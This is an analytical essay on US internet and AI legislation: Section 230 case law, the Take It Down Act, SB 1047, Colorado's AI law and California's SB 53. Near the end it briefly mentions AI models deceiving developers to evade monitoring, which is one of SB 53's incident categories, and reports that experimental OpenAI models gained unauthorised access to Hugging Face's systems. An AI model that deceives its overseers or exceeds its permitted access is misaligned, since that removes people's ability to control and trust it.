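Congress tried a different design in the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. The Act also gave platforms one year to set up a system for removal requests. Since 19 May 2026, a platform that receives a valid request has had 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty, and each violation can cost more than $50,000.

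Few people objected to the bill's aim, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Critics objected to the removal system. EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that people would use it against lawful material, such as news photographs, satire and legal pornography, and that platforms would remove the material without checking. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against the abuse of intimate images and had long wanted a criminal law, also opposed the removal provision because it expected false complaints and selective enforcement. Trump gave critics an example in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online".

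The calculation favors removal even more strongly for one image than it did for Craigslist. If a post is worth ten cents to a platform and an unlawful refusal to remove it costs $50,000, removal is cheaper whenever the chance of a penalty exceeds 1 in 500,000. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is also immune from suits over the removal. The DMCA lets users send a counter-notice to get lawful material restored and makes people liable for knowingly false complaints, but the removal provisions of the Take It Down Act do neither.

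FOSTA's critics feared that whole services would close. Under the 48-hour removal rule, a platform can comply one image at a time, so the likelier harm is that it will quietly remove individual posts. Small sites may still close, because a volunteer who runs a forum has to meet the deadline even on a holiday weekend.

By early December 2026 the removal duty had been in force for six and a half months, too short a time to judge it by its cases. At the same point, no one had been charged under FOSTA's new felony, but Craigslist had removed its personal ads seven months earlier. Early evidence is more likely to come from platforms' figures on how many requests they receive and refuse, which the Act does not require them to publish. Until they do, the closest guide is the record of copyright notices under the DMCA, which led to many wrongful removals.

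## Section 230 and the ruling that set its reach

Within 21 months of Section 230 becoming law, a federal appeals court had interpreted its main sentence, and almost every later court adopted that interpretation. By contrast, website owners waited five years for an appeals court to interpret the new felony in FOSTA, the 2018 law that cut back Section 230's immunity.

### The Prodigy ruling and the sentence that answered it

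Under American libel law in the early 1990s, a publisher, such as a newspaper, could be liable for a libel in its pages even if it did not know the statement was defamatory. But a distributor, such as a bookshop, was liable only if it knew or had reason to know.

Two New York courts had to decide whether an online service should be treated as a publisher or a distributor. In 1991 a federal judge ruled that CompuServe was a distributor because it did not review what appeared on its forums. In 1995 a state judge ruled that Prodigy was a publisher, in a case over an anonymous user's post accusing the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy had rules against insulting posts and screened its message boards, which the judge thought made it more like a newspaper. Together, the rulings made it legally safest for an online service not to moderate at all.

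Representative Christopher Cox, a Republican who used both services, read about the ruling in the news and wrote a bill with Ron Wyden, a Democrat. Cox (2022) recalls in *Section 230* that no company or lobbyist had contacted either of them. The House adopted the proposal 420 to 4 in August 1995, and it became law in February 1996.

Under Section 230's central sentence, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A second clause protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* (Rozenshtein, 2023) points out that Congress could have overturned the Prodigy ruling just by forbidding courts to treat a service as a publisher because it moderates. The sentence Congress passed is broader but does not mention distributors, so in 1996 a lawyer could have argued either that it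 covered distributor liability or that it did not.

| Situation | Immunity only as a publisher | Immunity as a distributor too |
|---|---|---|
| The site does not know about a user's libel | Not liable | Not liable |
| The victim tells the site, which leaves the libel up | Can be liable | Not liable |
| The site helped to write the libel | Can be liable | Can be liable |

### Zeran v. America Online

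The second row was the one that mattered to Kenneth Zeran, who ran a business from his home in Seattle. On 25 April 1995, six days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on an America Online (AOL) message board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The post told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's number. He called AOL, which promised to remove the post, but new ones appeared over the following days. By the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Then an Oklahoma City radio announcer read the message on air and urged listeners to call him.

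Zeran sued AOL, not the person who wrote the posts, for reacting too slowly after he reported them. This was a claim against AOL as a distributor. In *Zeran v. America Online*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) rejected it for the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Virginia.

His first reason was that the word "publisher" includes distributors. In libel law, everyone who takes part in spreading a statement publishes it, though distributors are held to a more lenient standard. Once a victim complains, an online service has to decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post, and Wilkinson considered that a publisher's decision.

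The other reason was a prediction that if a complaint could make a service liable, the service would have to investigate each one quickly and make a legal judgment about it. Since it could be sued for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, it would usually remove the post, whether or not it was libellous. Searching for bad posts would increase the service's knowledge of them, and so its liability, so it would stop looking. Anyone who disliked a post could also threaten its host for free by sending a complaint.

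Wilkinson described extreme consequences to widen an immunity, much as Kozinski did in Nosal's case to narrow a criminal law. Wilkinson's prediction about removals proved right under the DMCA's notice system for copyright, which Congress adopted less than a year later. But video sites, forums and social networks grew enormously under those rules and kept moderating.

### Why other courts followed

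The Supreme Court declined to hear Zeran's appeal in June 1998. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc* lists federal courts in several parts of the country that adopted Wilkinson's reasoning. State courts adopted it too. In *Doe v. AOL*, a Florida mother alleged that AOL had known a man was using its chat rooms to sell sexual images of her son. Like Zeran, she sued AOL as a distributor, and the Florida Supreme Court ruled against her in 2001 by four votes to three.

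California came closest to rejecting this broad reading of Section 230. An appeals court there held that a person who knowingly reposted a libel could be liable as a distributor, but the Supreme Court of California reversed that ruling in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* in 2006. The justices admitted that protecting people who deliberately spread libels had "disturbing implications", but they considered the law settled and left any change to Congress. Congress had already given some sign of approval in 2002, when a House committee wrote in a report on a different bill that courts had interpreted the immunity correctly, citing Zeran's case as an example.

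Ballon (2017), in *Zeran v. AOL and Its Inconsistent Legacy*, found that no court had rejected *Zeran* in a binding opinion in twenty years. In its twelfth opinion on Section 230, the Ninth Circuit dismissed a libel claim against Facebook and spent barely a sentence on the point.

The outcome depended partly on chance. Zeran had filed his suit in Oklahoma, and a judge moved it to Virginia, where AOL had its headquarters. If the suit had stayed in Oklahoma, a different appeals court would have written the first opinion. That court might have chosen the narrower reading, which had reasonable arguments behind it, and later judges would have had to start from its decision. No such early ruling settled the disputed definition in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

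The form of the law also helped the ruling to last. An immunity usually ends a suit before either side collects evidence, so few cases produced facts that might have made a judge reconsider. No regulator could revise the ruling either. In 2020 the Trump administration asked the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones, to narrow the immunity by rule. Cox and Wyden (2020), in *Reply Comments of Co-Authors of Section 230*, told the commission that Congress had meant to keep it out of the subject altogether. The commission never issued a rule.

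### What Congress meant

Critics have attacked the ruling from the start. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* calls it ironic that the judges found a broad aim of promoting free speech in a provision of the "Communications Decency Act" written to encourage the screening of adult material. Fordham Law News' *'AOL v. Zeran'* (2017) reports a similar view from the law professor Olivier Sylvain, under a headline that calls the ruling a "cyberlibertarian hack".

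Rozenshtein argues, more carefully, that Congress may well have used "publisher" in the narrow sense, because it was reacting to the Prodigy ruling, which had treated publishers and distributors as separate categories. The same act made it a crime to knowingly display indecent material to children, and Justice Clarence Thomas has argued that Congress was therefore unlikely to have given immunity to companies that knowingly left illegal material up.

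Cox answers that the indecency rules came from a rival bill by Senator James Exon, which Cox's own bill was meant to replace. No member spoke for Exon's approach in the House debate, and negotiators put both bills into the final act because 84 senators had already voted for Exon's. This explains the odd pairing, but Congress still enacted both, and Cox and Wyden were only two of its members.

Statements by Cox and Wyden, who wrote Section 230, don't quite settle Zeran's question. They told the commission that they never wanted websites to have to monitor everything their users post, but Zeran mainly wanted AOL to act on complaints he had already made, which requires much less. In January 2023 the two urged the Supreme Court to respect the precedents that had built up (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Sen. Wyden and former Rep. Cox Urge Supreme Court To Uphold Precedent*, 2023), so they evidently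 accept the broad reading.

But Cox thinks some courts have extended the immunity too far. In 2018 California's highest court let the review site Yelp ignore an order to remove a review that a judge had found libellous. Cox had not intended that, and would reword the law to prevent it. He also objects to the 2016 ruling for Backpage, and to one that protected a man who edited a libellous email and posted it on his own website. Cox thinks courts mostly got the law right, so his complaints are good evidence that the immunity grew beyond its sponsors' plans.

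### The indecency rules that nobody enforced

Exon's rules made it a crime, with up to two years in prison, to send "indecent" messages to anyone under 18 or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. Critics gave the rules a worst-case reading, with Representative Nancy Pelosi saying they would chill serious discussion of HIV. When President Clinton signed the act, he predicted that courts would find the rules unconstitutional.

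The American Civil Liberties Union sued at once, and federal courts had blocked the rules by that summer. In June 1997, the Supreme Court largely accepted the critics' reading in *Reno v. ACLU*. The majority noted that a parent who emailed birth control advice to their 17-year-old at college could go to prison if people in the college town found the advice offensive. The government had argued that the rules applied only to people who knew they were addressing a minor. The Court answered that an opponent of any online discussion could give participants that knowledge by logging on and announcing that a 17-year-old child was present.

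The justices refused to save the indecency rules by reading them narrowly, because the wording did not allow it. Seven voted to strike the rules down entirely, and the other two would have kept a small part. No one was tried for violating the rules while their validity was in doubt, so there is no enforcement record to compare with the warnings.

### Predictions of ruin in Gonzalez v. Google

Worst-case predictions are usually made to oppose a new law, but in *Gonzalez v. Google* companies made them to defend an old one, Section 230. Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American student, died in the Islamic State attacks on Paris in November 2015. Her family sued Google, arguing that its video site YouTube had recommended the group's videos and that Section 230 did not cover a site's own recommendations.

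Google's general counsel, Halimah DeLaine Prado, warned that a ruling for the family would leave people to choose between "overly curated mainstream sites or fringe sites flooded with objectionable content" (Axios, *Google tells Supreme Court*, 2023). The company predicted that the internet would become "a disorganized mess and a litigation minefield", according to Gizmodo. Microsoft, Meta, Reddit, Yelp, Craigslist and dozens of others also filed briefs. The justices were openly unsure of themselves at the hearing, and Justice Elena Kagan joked that they were not "the nine greatest experts on the Internet".

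The U.S. Supreme Court left the question undecided in *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023). On the same day, in a similar suit against Twitter, the Court ruled unanimously that hosting and recommending a terrorist group's posts in the ordinary way did not amount to helping with an attack. The Gonzalez family's claims seemed to fail for the same reason, with or without the immunity.

This shows a gap in Google's forecast, because a company without immunity is not automatically liable. The plaintiff must still prove that it broke another law, and the First Amendment protects much of what websites publish. The forecast was stronger on cost, because without immunity even a weak suit can last long enough to require documents and testimony, which a large company can afford much more easily than a small forum. Europe is a rough comparison. Since 2000, EU law has protected a host only until it learns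 of illegal material, and the big American platforms operate there anyway. But European courts generally make the loser pay the winner's legal fees, which discourages weak suits.

### Anderson v. TikTok

Tawainna Anderson filed one of the briefs supporting the Gonzalez family. Her ten-year-old daughter, Nylah, died in 2021 after trying the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok had put a video of it on Nylah's "For You" page, the feed its software chooses for each user. A trial judge dismissed Anderson's suit under Section 230.

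In August 2024 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, revived the claims over that recommendation. It relied on a Supreme Court opinion from the previous month, which had largely agreed with technology trade groups challenging state content moderation laws that choosing and arranging posts is expression by the platform. The Third Circuit concluded that a recommendation is therefore TikTok's own speech, not information provided by someone else. It added that the answer might differ for a video that a user had searched for. Judge Paul Matey would have gone further and restored the distributor liability that Zeran had sought.

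This was close to the ruling that Google had warned about, at least for three states. More than two years later, platforms still recommend posts there, and no major service has withdrawn. This is a weak test of Google's warning, though, because the court did not decide that TikTok was at fault and other courts have refused to follow its ruling. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit, which had decided Zeran's case, dismissed a suit claiming that Facebook's recommendations had radicalised the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015. It held that arranging posts is part of publishing them. Platforms may also have quietly stopped recommending some lawful material, which would be hard for outsiders to detect.

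### Suits over product design

Other plaintiffs have avoided the question of who published what by suing platforms as manufacturers. The model for these suits is a 2021 Ninth Circuit ruling, *Lemmon v. Snap*. Three young men died in a high-speed car crash shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Their parents argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving. The court let them sue because Snap could have made its product safer without removing or checking anything its users posted. Cox approves of the decision as a straightforward application of the law.

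The approach has limits. In rejecting the suit against Grindr, the Ninth Circuit also dismissed the claims about the app's design, because Grindr could have met the alleged duties only by changing how it handled users' messages. Much therefore depends on whether a judge sees a feature as machinery or as a way of presenting posts. In 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled feature by feature in a large group of federal suits over social media and children's mental health, allowing claims about weak parental controls but blocking those about endless feeds.

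A California state court let more claims proceed, and the first such case against the platforms to reach a jury went to trial in Los Angeles in early 2026. A 20-year-old woman said that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay had addicted her as a child and harmed her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Jurors were to consider the features, not the posts. In March they found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, 70 percent of it from Meta. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its apps. Meta and Google said they would appeal.

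The $6 million is trivial for these companies, but thousands of similar claims are pending, and those plaintiffs may use the verdict in settlement talks, much as Illinois plaintiffs used the White Castle ruling. The Los Angeles verdict rested on a feature-by-feature argument that hardly anyone had in mind in 1996, when the dispute was over libel on message boards.

Makers of AI chatbots are in a different position because their software writes the words itself. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots had talked at length with her 14-year-old son before he killed himself. The company relied on the First Amendment instead of Section 230. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product. The parties settled in January 2026, so the case produced no appeals ruling that could set the law for chatbots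 as Zeran's did for message boards.

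## AI bills vetoed or rewritten before enforcement

The six laws discussed so far stayed in force long enough for courts, regulators or private plaintiffs to test predictions about them, but two of the most disputed American AI measures were never enforced. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, and Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI and discrimination before it took effect. Lawmakers had already changed or postponed both in response to critics. The warnings can't be compared with an enforcement record, but it is still possible to check whether a clause contained the words a critic relied on and what lawmakers then did to it.

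### SB 1047 between February and August 2024

SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, amended it several times. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, listed the last major changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares the bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), with the version that reached the governor, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

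| Clause | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 calculations, or likely to perform similarly | Trained with more than 10^26 calculations costing more than $100 million |
| Safety standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Shutdown | All copies in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | Only copies the developer controls |
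| False safety statements | Perjury | Existing law on false documents |
| Modified versions | Original developer's responsibility, without limit | Passes to anyone who spends over $10 million on enough further training |
| Civil penalties | For violations | Only for violations that cause harm or imminent risk |

### Perjury and prison

The February text of SB 1047 required a developer who judged a model safe to certify this to the state under penalty of perjury. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quotes a letter organised by Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups. The letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the trade group Chamber of Progress said that perjury in California carries up to four years in prison.

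In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) answered that perjury requires a knowing lie and that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." He was right, and this is also why Dean Ball's earlier warning about felonies was wrong.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener. It conceded that his account of perjury was generally correct, but objected that officers would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might reasonably cause, which is more a judgment than a fact. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative.

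Wiener removed the perjury clause two weeks later. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the prison claim among four major misrepresentations by opponents. Opponents had therefore used a false claim to get the clause removed, but the paper suggests the removal might not matter much, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and seldom win.

### A guarantee of safety before training

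Opponents also said that developers would have to prove their models safe. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, from a group of organisations, used the word "guarantee". Brookings replied that the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. That was true by the summer, but the February wording gave more support to the critics' claim, because it required a developer to exclude the possibility that a model might even "come close" to a hazardous capability.

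A developer could escape most of the bill's duties by showing, before training a model, that it was not hazardous. The California Chamber of Commerce called this timing a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent companies from training advanced models at all.

*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (June 2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and criticized widespread "misconception". But it quoted the Chamber's objection at length and agreed that asking developers to assess a model that did not yet exist was confusing. The Chamber's conclusion was still wrong, because a developer who did not qualify for the exemption could train the model by meeting the other duties.

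The committee fixed this by removing the exemption, so every developer of a covered model now had the full set of duties. A critic had found a real flaw, and fixing it made the bill stricter. In August, Wiener also amended the bill to let developers specify their safety tests before releasing a model instead of before training it.

### Which models the bill covered

The February definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations "in 2024", and any model likely to score about as well on standard tests. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so the second part could eventually have covered models from a small company with a modest budget. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* explains that the phrase "in 2024" had survived earlier drafting by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove it.

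By June the bill covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. Wiener wrote that he added this requirement to avoid covering startups by accident. Critics who had warned about the reach of the first definition could therefore claim some success, but no one can know how a court would have applied that definition.

In August a16z insisted that the bill still covered startups. Its letter mixed a correct reading of the text with weaker ones:

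- It said that training costs at young AI companies often exceeded $100 million. Its evidence was that some had raised that much from investors, which is different from spending it on computing for one model.
- It said that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But the bill's definition of a developer required a large amount of computing for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data.
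- It said that fine-tuning had no minimum cost. This was correct, because the June text set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 calculations but no dollar figure.

The amendments of 15 August added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which no agency could change.

The letter also predicted that cheaper computing would bring many more startups under the bill. But as computing gets cheaper, a startup has to do more calculations to reach the bill's dollar minimum. Suppose 10^26 calculations cost $100 million in 2024 and half as much in 2027. A startup that spent $60 million in 2027 could do 1.2 × 10^26 calculations and still be exempt. For this reason, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, expected the dollar figures to be the limits that mattered.

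Some criticism was out of date by the time it appeared. Jess Miers, a law professor who had worked for Chamber of Progress, attacked the final bill in Techdirt's *SB 1047* while the bill awaited the governor's decision. She described a "positive safety determination" and "hazardous capabilities", terms that lawmakers had removed. She also called Google's BERT a covered model, though BERT dates from 2018 and is much smaller than GPT-3, which she placed far below the threshold.

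### Open models and the shutdown clause

The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The February version defined this as stopping "all copies and derivative models" on any computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". Wiener said he had only ever meant copies that the developer controlled, but the clause did not say whose computers counted. The developer of an open model cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so on the broad reading nobody could lawfully release an open model above the threshold.

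In June, the committee amended the bill so that the duty covered modified versions and copies only if they were "controlled by a developer". The committee wrote in its analysis that the open-source community could "rest easy". Wiener wrote on 1 July that the point was now "crystal clear".

A month later, a16z pointed out that the new definition was not quite clear. Of its three parts, the one for the original covered model still did not mention control. Brookings considered this part ambiguous because the bill elsewhere treated unmodified copies as derivatives. Lawmakers then added the missing reference to control. A judge might well have read the bill the same way without it, but the change meant developers did not need a court ruling to find out.

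In August Representative Zoe Lofgren, a senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, was still warning that kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems that spring up around AI models", in a letter published by the committee's Democrats. Mowshowitz thought the opposite of what critics claimed was true, and that the clause required less of open models than of closed ones because developers of open models did not have to shut down copies they could not reach.

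### Liability for what others do with a model

Lofgren also objected that the bill would make developers responsible when other people misused their models, and that developers would therefore stop releasing them openly. This was probably the most serious of the worst-case claims, because even the bill's supporters accepted part of it.

Under the early drafts, the original developer remained responsible for a model no matter how much someone else retrained it. Brookings called this a real problem with the bill. The version before the committee in June shifted responsibility to whoever retrained the model once the new training used a quarter of the original computing power. Mowshowitz had proposed that fraction in May, though others may have suggested it too.

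The committee's amendments replaced the fraction with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 calculations. But in its own analysis, the committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety through all the retraining below that threshold. Leaked figures, which the committee warned might be unreliable, put GPT-4's training data at about 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI said that fine-tuning could start to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of that training data. A developer would have had to answer for changes made with anything from that amount up to almost a third of the original computing, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". The committee kept the threshold but let a state agency update it from 2027.

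The August amendments narrowed liability further, making a developer responsible only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm. Ball had imagined a hacker who writes his own malicious code and asks a chatbot only to polish a phishing email aimed at a wastewater plant. He compared blaming the AI company to "prosecuting Ford because a Mustang was used in a bank heist". Under the final text, such help would probably not have counted as materially enabling the attack, and liability would also have required mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

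Ball still objected to the amended bill, writing in Hyperdimensional that it would amount "in essence" to strict liability, or liability without fault, especially for open models. The text required only reasonable care, so he was predicting how juries would apply that standard. He had hoped that the quality of a developer's safety plan would largely decide whether it was liable, but the final text made the plan only one of many things that courts and juries could consider. Mowshowitz and Wiener replied that victims could already sue a careless developer under ordinary negligence law. Neither prediction was tested because the bill was vetoed.

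### What the amendments cost

Wiener also dropped penalties for unsafe practices that had not yet caused harm or an imminent risk, as the AI company Anthropic had requested. Under the June version, a developer that skipped its safety plan could have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, or $10 million for a $100 million model. Under the final version, it would have owed nothing unless the violation caused harm or an imminent threat, although the attorney general could still have asked a court to order a change. Brookings judged that removing these penalties "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill.

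Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", as techyes reported. Most opponents did not change their position. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked the Assembly for its improvements in a letter but still saw "substantial problems". The Senate had passed the stricter bill 32–1 in May. It approved the weaker one 29–9 in August, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.

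### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also thought it was too strict on large models used for basic tasks. He did not mention prison, kill switches or open models. He rejected the argument that California should not act on the issue.

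So Governor Newsom's stated reasons had little to do with the worst-case readings. But a veto message doesn't have to give every reason, and the campaign against the bill may have made a veto easier. Newsom asked researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, to help develop new safeguards. Fortune (2024) described Li as a vocal opponent of the bill. The next year California enacted a narrower law, SB 53.

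### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's SB 24-205 became law in May 2024. It covered AI systems that make, or substantially influence, important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care. It required companies that built or used these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, age, sex or disability. Companies that used the systems also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's effects every year, and let people appeal unfavourable decisions.

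Businesses found the word "impact" especially hard to apply. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60 of every 100 men who apply and 45 of every 100 women. The women's rate is three-quarters of the men's, below the four-fifths threshold that federal agencies have long used as a warning sign. But the gap may be lawful if the tool measures something the job requires, and often only a court can settle that. A small company that bought the tool might have no way to learn what caused the gap, but it would still have to judge whether the risk was foreseeable.

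Supporters could point to limits in the text. The law covered only discrimination that was already unlawful, and a company that followed its procedures was presumed to have taken reasonable care. Only Colorado's attorney general could sue, which ruled out the private lawsuits that made Illinois's biometric law so expensive.

The officials in charge of Colorado's AI law were among those asking for changes. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, objecting that it regulated discriminatory results regardless of intent. A month later, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, publicly promised to revise it. Enforcers generally answer a worst-case reading by promising restraint, as the Justice Department did with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Weiser, who would have brought the cases, agreed that the text needed work.

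Lawmakers found it harder to agree on new text. A bill to amend the law failed in May 2025, when Weiser and Polis were asking for a delay until January 2027. In a special session that August, lawmakers delayed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that singled out Colorado's law, warning that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on different groups. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state laws that require changes to truthful AI output would conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado law, and the Justice Department joined the case.

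The legislature replaced the law in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The new act, SB 26-189, applies from January 2027 and drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the yearly assessments. The remaining duties are mostly about informing people. Companies must tell them when automated technology plays a part in an important decision, explain an unfavourable result, and give them a chance to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

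No company ever had to comply with the original law, so the claim that it was unworkable was never tested. Weiser's doubts make the claim more credible, but he was also a politician in a state that wanted to attract technology companies.

### Warnings that change the text

Warnings that persuade lawmakers distort any count of how often critics turn out to be right. The invented critic's 26 warnings covered 8 harmful bills and 18 harmless ones, a success rate of about 31 percent. If lawmakers respond by fixing 6 of the harmful bills and needlessly weakening 6 of the harmless ones, 14 bills pass unchanged and only 2 of them do harm. The critic then seems to be right 14 percent of the time, although the warnings were just as good as before and prevented most of the harm.

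The same example also counts against such critics, because six harmless bills lost provisions that would have worked. Nobody will ever be able to show that they would have worked, since they never took effect.

SB 1047 supports both views. Critics found a shutdown clause that did not say whose copies it covered, an exemption that developers had to claim before any testing, and a rule that left developers responsible for a model after a stranger retrained it. Fixing these problems while SB 1047 was still a bill was much faster than fixing them in court. Static Control waited more than a year and a half for a court to narrow the DMCA, and FOSTA's critics waited five years for an appeals court to interpret that law.

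But lawmakers also gave way to mistaken criticism. Brookings thought the false claim about guarantees had probably helped remove the "reasonable assurance" standard, which likely demanded more care than its replacement. Y Combinator's mistaken claim about prison was also among the complaints that preceded the removal of the perjury clause, which is evidence against the charitable view that critics change a text only when they name a clause and a remedy.

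Colorado is harder to judge because lawmakers removed the law's central duty before it took effect, instead of defining when a company had done enough to meet it. Had the law started as written, the businesses' reading would have looked exaggerated if Weiser's office had sued only companies that ignored obvious discrimination, and accurate if companies had stopped using hiring software altogether. The replacement is also weak evidence that lawmakers were persuaded by that reading, since they may have changed the law partly to avoid defending it in the federal lawsuit.

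## AI laws in force in California and the European Union

Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Parts of the EU's AI Act have applied since February 2025. Unlike SB 1047 and Colorado's first AI law, SB 53 and the AI Act now have a record, although nobody is known to have paid a fine under either.

### What SB 53 requires

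SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as SB 1047. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

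The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models. An early analysis for the California Assembly called the bill a "light-touch approach" because it required developers only to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes the model commits on its own, or loss of control over the model.

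The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident," which developers have to report to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

| Kind of incident | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or changes or steals them | A person dies or suffers bodily injury |
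| A catastrophic risk comes about | Harm results |
| The developer loses control of a model | A person dies or suffers bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this | The deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |

A violation of SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the attorney general can sue for that penalty, though employees can sue a company that punishes them for reporting a danger. The law therefore lacks the two features that made Illinois's biometric law so expensive, which were private plaintiffs and a fixed sum for every violation.

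### Predictions about SB 53

Opponents made milder predictions than they had about SB 1047. When Newsom signed the law, Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that it could squeeze out startups and entrench the biggest companies. OpenAI lobbied against the bill and had asked Newsom to count compliance with the EU's rules or a federal agreement as compliance with California's.

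Dean Ball, whose reading of SB 1047 had been alarming, wrote in August 2025 that the drafters of SB 53 had respected technical reality and shown some restraint. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, arguing that it would legally require what the leading companies already did voluntarily.

Other critics thought the law was too weak. CalMatters (2025) reported their view that it would fall short "no matter how well it is enforced" because its definition of catastrophic risk left out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, blamed technology industry lobbying for weakening it. According to a later analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers had limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm, excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and reduced the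 maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

The good-faith exception addressed the complaint about perjury raised against SB 1047. The change to the definition of an incident got less attention but mattered within a year.

### A promise that the company writes

The first public allegation of a breach came less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and its published framework seemed to require extra safeguards against misbehavior by models with that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied.

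The watchdog read OpenAI's framework literally, while OpenAI read it according to its purpose. Ball and Mowshowitz had disagreed about SB 1047 in much the same way, although here the disputed text was the company's own. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. This gives companies an incentive to promise less, because they would then have fewer commitments they could break. Andreessen Horowitz had predicted something similar about SB 1047, expecting lawyers to make its safety certificates less informative.

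### An incident below the threshold

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

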